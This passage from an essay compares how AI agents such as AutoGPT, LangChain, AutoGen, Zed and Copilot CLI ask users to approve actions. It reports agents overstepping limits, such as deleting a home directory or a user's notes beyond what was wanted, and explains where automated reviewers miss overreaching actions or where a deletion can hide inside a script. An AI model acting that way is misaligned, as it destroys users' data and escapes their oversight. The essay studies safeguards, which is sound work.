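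He wrote, "For now, AutoGPT is harmless", and he wanted people to run experiments at every stage to find out how much damage agents could do. On this view, a foolish run in continuous mode could be useful because it might reveal a type of failure that a careful user would have prevented, at a time when the likely harm was a wasted evening or a deleted folder.

The argument is about society's safety over many years, so it isn't a reason for an individual user to turn off approval and risk losing a folder so that others can learn from it. It also depends on someone noticing what went wrong and telling others. People who left AutoGPT running unattended were poorly placed to do that, whereas someone approving each step could at least say which command had caused the trouble. Step approval may therefore have been better for learning from failures, even if it prevented some of them.

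Mowshowitz also discussed an objection from the writer Sarah Constantin. She doubted that programs like AutoGPT were the kind of agent that could threaten humanity, because they lacked a real understanding of cause and effect and couldn't keep a goal as their picture of the world changed. If she was right, watching them fail might teach people little about the systems that would matter later. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced and expected years of tinkering to supply much of what was missing.

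Some of the lessons also applied to later agents. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, which run from February 2024 to March 2026, include the same kinds of problems, such as agents that misunderstood a goal, users who switched off approval and requests that hid what a script would do. But the damage was no longer always small. In 40% of cases with a known outcome, users couldn't fully recover their files or undo the harm. Developers were still shipping agents with much the same prompt, although warnings about approval dated back to AutoGPT.

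## What options lay between asking every time and never asking?

AutoGPT's users could review every command, one command per batch, or none. These settings changed only how often the program requested approval. Developers could also change what users approved: a type of command, a whole plan or a budget. Some other agents in 2023 had already moved away from AutoGPT's design, though often just by requesting fewer approvals.

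### Defaults in other agents of 2023

BabyAGI, which the Seattle investor Yohei Nakajima published at about the same time as AutoGPT, had no approval step. Its README describes an infinite loop in which the program takes the first task from a list, has a model complete it, stores the result, and then has the model write new tasks and reorder the list. The README's warning about running the script continuously concerns high API usage, which meant a high bill from OpenAI.

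Kahn reported that Nakajima's original version didn't act on the model's answers, so this was less reckless than it sounds. If a task was to email a customer, the program only produced text about an email. The user had little to approve apart from the spending. But other developers soon built versions that acted on the internet, and any that kept Nakajima's loop unchanged did so without asking the user.

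One group of those developers worked on LangChain, an open-source toolkit for connecting language models to prompts and tools. LangChain had its own version of AutoGPT, with a setting called human_in_the_loop that was off by default, so developers who didn't change it got something like continuous mode. Turning it on didn't restore step approval, because the code asked for input only after running each command, which was too late to prevent a file from being deleted.

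The code was also supposed to exit if the user typed "q" or "stop". But it added a line break in front of the user's text before comparing it with those words, so they never matched. Typing "stop" only added the word to the agent's memory, and the loop continued. A comment mentions stopping at a continuous limit, but the code only counts cycles and never checks the count. LangChain's developers seem to have copied the outline of AutoGPT's loop but not all of its ways of stopping.

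Open Interpreter, which answers requests by writing code and running it on the user's computer, required the user to confirm before any code ran, unless they had added the flag "--auto-run". Willison (2024), in *open-interpreter*, reported that the program generated Python, asked his permission and ran it directly on his machine. AutoGPT's request to run a Python file showed only the file's name, whereas Open Interpreter displayed the code it was about to run, although this helped only users who could read Python.

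Open Interpreter's documentation also lists the model's own judgement as a safeguard, on the grounds that GPT-4 refuses to run obviously destructive code. Models that people run on their own computers are less likely to refuse, according to the documentation, so confirmation matters more for those users.

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presented a framework for building applications from agents that send each other messages. In a typical set-up, an assistant agent writes code and a "user proxy" agent stands in for the person. According to AutoGen's early reference documentation, the user proxy's default mode, called ALWAYS, asked for human input every time the proxy received a message. Anything the person typed went back to the assistant as a reply, and if they typed nothing, the program ran the code in the message.

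Pressing Enter on its own therefore approved the code in AutoGen, though it never approved anything in AutoGPT. AutoGen's choice matched what people expect from command-line programs, but it made approval even easier than typing "y" and let a stray keypress run code.

AutoGen had two other modes. NEVER didn't prompt the user at all, and TERMINATE did so only when the agents were about to finish or had reached a maximum number of automatic replies. According to AutoGen's tutorial, TERMINATE was the default for developers who used its more general agent class. This mode would have suited the science digest that drew on a single website, because it prompted the user when the missing sources were easiest to notice, but it would not have prevented a deletion halfway through.

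| Program | Default | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | Asks before each command | Batches; continuous mode |
| BabyAGI | Never asks | None described in the README |
| LangChain's version of AutoGPT | Never asks | Asks after each command |
| Open Interpreter | Asks before running code | Never asks |
| AutoGen, user proxy | Asks at every message, before running any code in it | Asks at the end or at a cap; never asks |

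Users of AutoGPT and Open Interpreter chose the setting themselves. Developers who built applications with LangChain or AutoGen chose it in code, and the people who used those applications might never have known there was a choice.

Two other agents also let people intervene, but it is unclear what a new user got by default. SuperAGI (2023) had a "God Mode", in which the agent ran on its own, and a "Restricted Mode", in which it asked permission before using any tool. In June 2023, a contributor proposed adding a tool that would let the agent ask its user for guidance, similar to the command stevenic had wanted for AutoGPT. Reworkd, which made AgentGPT, added buttons to pause and resume an agent and called this a highly requested feature. Pausing only helps if the user notices a problem in time, but unlike pressing Ctrl+C in the early AutoGPT, it didn't make them lose the session.

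### Approving by kind of command

One remedy for approval fatigue is to require approval only for some kinds of command. For example, the user can approve all searches in advance, and the program then asks only before a deletion.

AutoGPT would have suited this approach well, because it did almost everything through named commands. Its developers could have listed the commands that needed approval, such as deleting files, writing files and running Python. The setting they later added for disabling commands was cruder, because it removed a command altogether.

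Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a detailed version of this design. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes rules that allow an action, refuse it or require confirmation. A rule can apply to a whole tool or only to commands and file paths that match a pattern. By default, the agent asks. When rules conflict, refusal takes priority over confirmation, and confirmation over permission. A user can let the agent edit most files, have it ask about a few, and forbid it to touch any that hold passwords.

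Some of Zed's rules apply whatever the user chooses. One blocks the usual terminal command for deleting everything in the home directory. In a case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent deleted everything in the home directory while trying to remove a file named "~". If the agent had used that command in Zed, the rule would have stopped it even if the user was not paying attention.

A rule that matches the form of a command can miss its effect. Zed's examples allow "npm run" and "cargo test" without asking. Programmers use both all the time, but both run code from the project, which the agent may have written a minute earlier. A user who allows them is close to allowing anything the agent can put in a test. AutoGPT's command for running Python files would have raised the same problem. If the program always asked about it, people working on code would soon have been pressing "y" out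 of habit again, and if it never asked, the other rules would have protected very little.

Rules are also poor at catching harm that builds up over several steps, as with the raw invoice rows in Hossain and colleagues' example. Sending a file to the auditor is the kind of action the user might have allowed in advance.

A careless answer can also last longer in Zed than in AutoGPT. An AutoGPT user who typed "y" without reading authorised only one command, and even a batch approval eventually ended. Zed's approval request includes options that save the decision as a rule, one of which covers the whole tool. A user who picks that one just to dismiss the request may not be asked about that tool again unless a narrower rule applies.

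### Approving a plan

A request to approve a single command can't show the user what the agent has left out, such as the other sources missing from the science digest. A plan that read "collect ten stories from Science News" would have made the omission obvious before the agent started work. Plan approval also replaces dozens of small questions with one, and Claude Code users were much more willing to reject a plan than a single command.

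Cognosys (2023), another maker of agents, used plan approval. In October 2023 the company removed its Autopilot and Copilot modes, saying this would reduce confusion. After that, its agents ran automatically once the user approved the plan. The user could pause an agent, review its output and edit it, but a pause took effect only after the current task finished.

With a plan, though, the user approves commands that the agent hasn't written yet. "Compare reviews and save a ranking" is a good plan for the headphones task, but it doesn't specify which sites the agent will visit or which files it will change. An agent also learns things as it works, so it shouldn't always stick to the plan. If a review site is offline, most users would want the agent to try another. A program that enforced the plan word for word would stop at the first surprise, but without any enforcement, the plan only describes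 what the agent will probably do.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, is closer to the second type. GitHub suggests that users work out a detailed plan with the agent, choose "Accept plan and build on autopilot", and enable all permissions if prompted. The agent can then alter or delete files outside the plan. Approving the plan and approving the commands are separate decisions, but a user who follows GitHub's advice makes them a few seconds apart and may well think of them as one.

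Copilot users can also continue with limited permissions, in which case the program automatically refuses any action that would need approval. GitHub warns that this may prevent the agent from finishing some tasks. It is still a sensible way to handle a user who is away, because Copilot can continue with other work, whereas AutoGPT could only wait for the user or, in continuous mode, go ahead with the action. GitHub recommends full permissions, though, so many users probably never see these refusals.

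### Capping steps or spending

Step approval keeps an agent idle whenever its user is away. With a cap, the user can decide how much they are willing to lose and then leave. They don't have to judge any commands, so a cap is useful for people who couldn't judge them.

A cap on the number of steps doesn't restrict what each step does, so an agent with a limit of ten can still delete a folder in step two. To choose a good number, the user needs some idea of how many steps the task will take, which new users are the least likely to have.

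The tools also differed in what happened at the cap. AutoGPT shut down when it reached its continuous limit. In TERMINATE mode, AutoGen prompted the user for input after the maximum number of automatic replies, and the count reset to zero if the user replied. A cap of ten therefore meant a check-in after every ten automatic replies. This was close to AutoGPT's batch approval, except that the batch size was fixed in advance instead of chosen each time.

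Copilot CLI has an optional cap on the number of steps the agent can take in autopilot mode. GitHub recommends it especially for automated runs, where nobody is present to intervene. GitHub's sample command sets the cap to 10 and gives the agent full permissions through the `--yolo` option. With those settings, the cap can stop an endless loop, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does within its ten steps.

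A cap on spending controls costs better than a cap on steps, because one step can cost many times as much as another. Reworkd put a daily usage limit on AgentGPT accounts to control its costs. Nakajima, whose BabyAGI users paid OpenAI themselves, told Kahn that people needed to understand what the services they used would cost, and that he communicated this risk clearly. The difference in who paid probably helps explain why Reworkd built a limit while Nakajima gave users a warning.

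### Letting a second model decide

An automated reviewer is a second model that checks commands before they run. It allows a command if it seems safe and within what the user asked for. Depending on the product, the program either asks the user about the remaining commands or refuses them and has the agent try something else. This is meant to deal with approval fatigue, since a model doesn't tire after fifty requests and can read a sixty-line script in an awkward format.

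VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three permission levels for agents in Microsoft's code editor. Under Manual permissions, the default, the user confirms every action that their settings don't already allow. Under Assisted permissions, a model assesses each action and the user decides on those it doesn't approve. Under Allow all, the agent runs every action without asking. Users must confirm a warning the first time they select either of the last two levels, which AutoGPT never required for continuous mode.

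Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real ones in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the others. The 17% figure is rough because each miss among only 52 cases adds about two percentage points.

Suppose that ten out of 10,000 actions are harmful, and that a reviewer with these error rates sends every action it blocks to a person.

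| | Asking about every action | Asking only about what the reviewer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for the person | 10,000 | About 48 |
| Questions about harmful actions | 10 | About 8 |
| Harmful actions that run without a question | 0 | About 2 |

With the reviewer, about one question in six concerns a harmful action, compared with one in 1,000 without it. People are much more likely to keep reading the requests when some are worth refusing. But about two harmful actions go ahead without anyone being asked. This is a very good trade for someone who was already approving requests without reading them, though it may be a bad one for someone who reads them all.

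In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not mean that it can delete the history. The reviewer has to infer what the user meant from the conversation, so it is weakest on a question that the user could usually answer easily if asked.

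AutoGPT's developers could have afforded something similar in 2023. A check on 500 tokens of goals and arguments would have cost about 1.5 cents at GPT-4's price, compared with 24 cents for a full-length step. It is much less certain that GPT-4 would have been a good enough reviewer, since it also wrote the bad commands. With the self-feedback option that AutoGPT later added, users instead had to pick out the doubtful commands and send them to the model.

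### One task under each option

Suppose the headphones user has a file of notes from last year, with no backup, and asks the agent to replace them with an up-to-date ranking. The agent issues six commands:

1. Search for headphones.
2. Open a review site.
3. Read the old notes.
4. Write the ranking to a new file.
5. Delete the old notes.
6. Declare the task complete.

Only the deletion is irreversible. The user meant the new ranking to replace the old one as a guide to buying headphones, and wanted to keep the notes. The table leaves out settings the user chose before the run.

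| What the person decides | Questions during the run | Does a question show the deletion before it runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Every command | 6 | Yes |
| One command in three ("y -3" each time) | 2 | No |
| One command in four ("y -4" each time) | 2 | Yes |
| What to say after each command (LangChain's version, with the setting on) | 5 | No |
| Which kinds need approval (here, deleting files and running code) | 1 | Yes |
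| Whether to accept the plan | 1 | Only if the plan mentions it |
| How many steps to allow (here, ten) | 0 | No |
| Only what a second model flags | 1 if it flags the deletion, otherwise 0 | Only if it flags the deletion |
| Nothing (continuous mode) | 0 | No |

Batches of three and four involve the same number of questions, but the user sees the deletion only with batches of four. That is pure luck, since nobody typing the number would know that the fifth command was the one to check.

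Asking by kind of command works best here, because the user gets only one question, about the command that matters. Under step approval, they see the same request after approving four harmless ones, when they are more likely to approve it without much thought. Whether approving a plan would help is less clear. The plan might well read "replace the old notes with the new ranking", which repeats the user's own words and hides the misunderstanding. The same phrase could mislead an automated reviewer, because "replace" sounds like permission to delete.

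Users can also combine these options. For example, a user could approve a plan, let the agent search and read without asking, require approval for deletions and set a cap of twenty steps. In a task with one deletion, the user would then answer two questions, one about the plan and one about the deletion, and the cap would limit the bill.

The results change if the agent puts the deletion in a script, even with no intent to hide it. Suppose its fourth command writes a short Python file that saves the ranking and removes the old notes, and its fifth runs that file. With step approval, the user still gets six prompts, but the deletion appears only in the fourth, inside an unbroken string of code. A program that asks only about certain kinds of action still asks one question, about running the script, and if it copies AutoGPT's format, the user sees only a file name. A second model might do better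 than either here, as long as the program gives it the text of the script.

AutoGPT's developers could have fixed part of this by including the script's text in the request to run it, without changing when the program asked. They could also have made the delete command move files to a separate folder, where the user could recover them. In the original six-command task, the user would then have got the notes back under every option in the table, including continuous mode.
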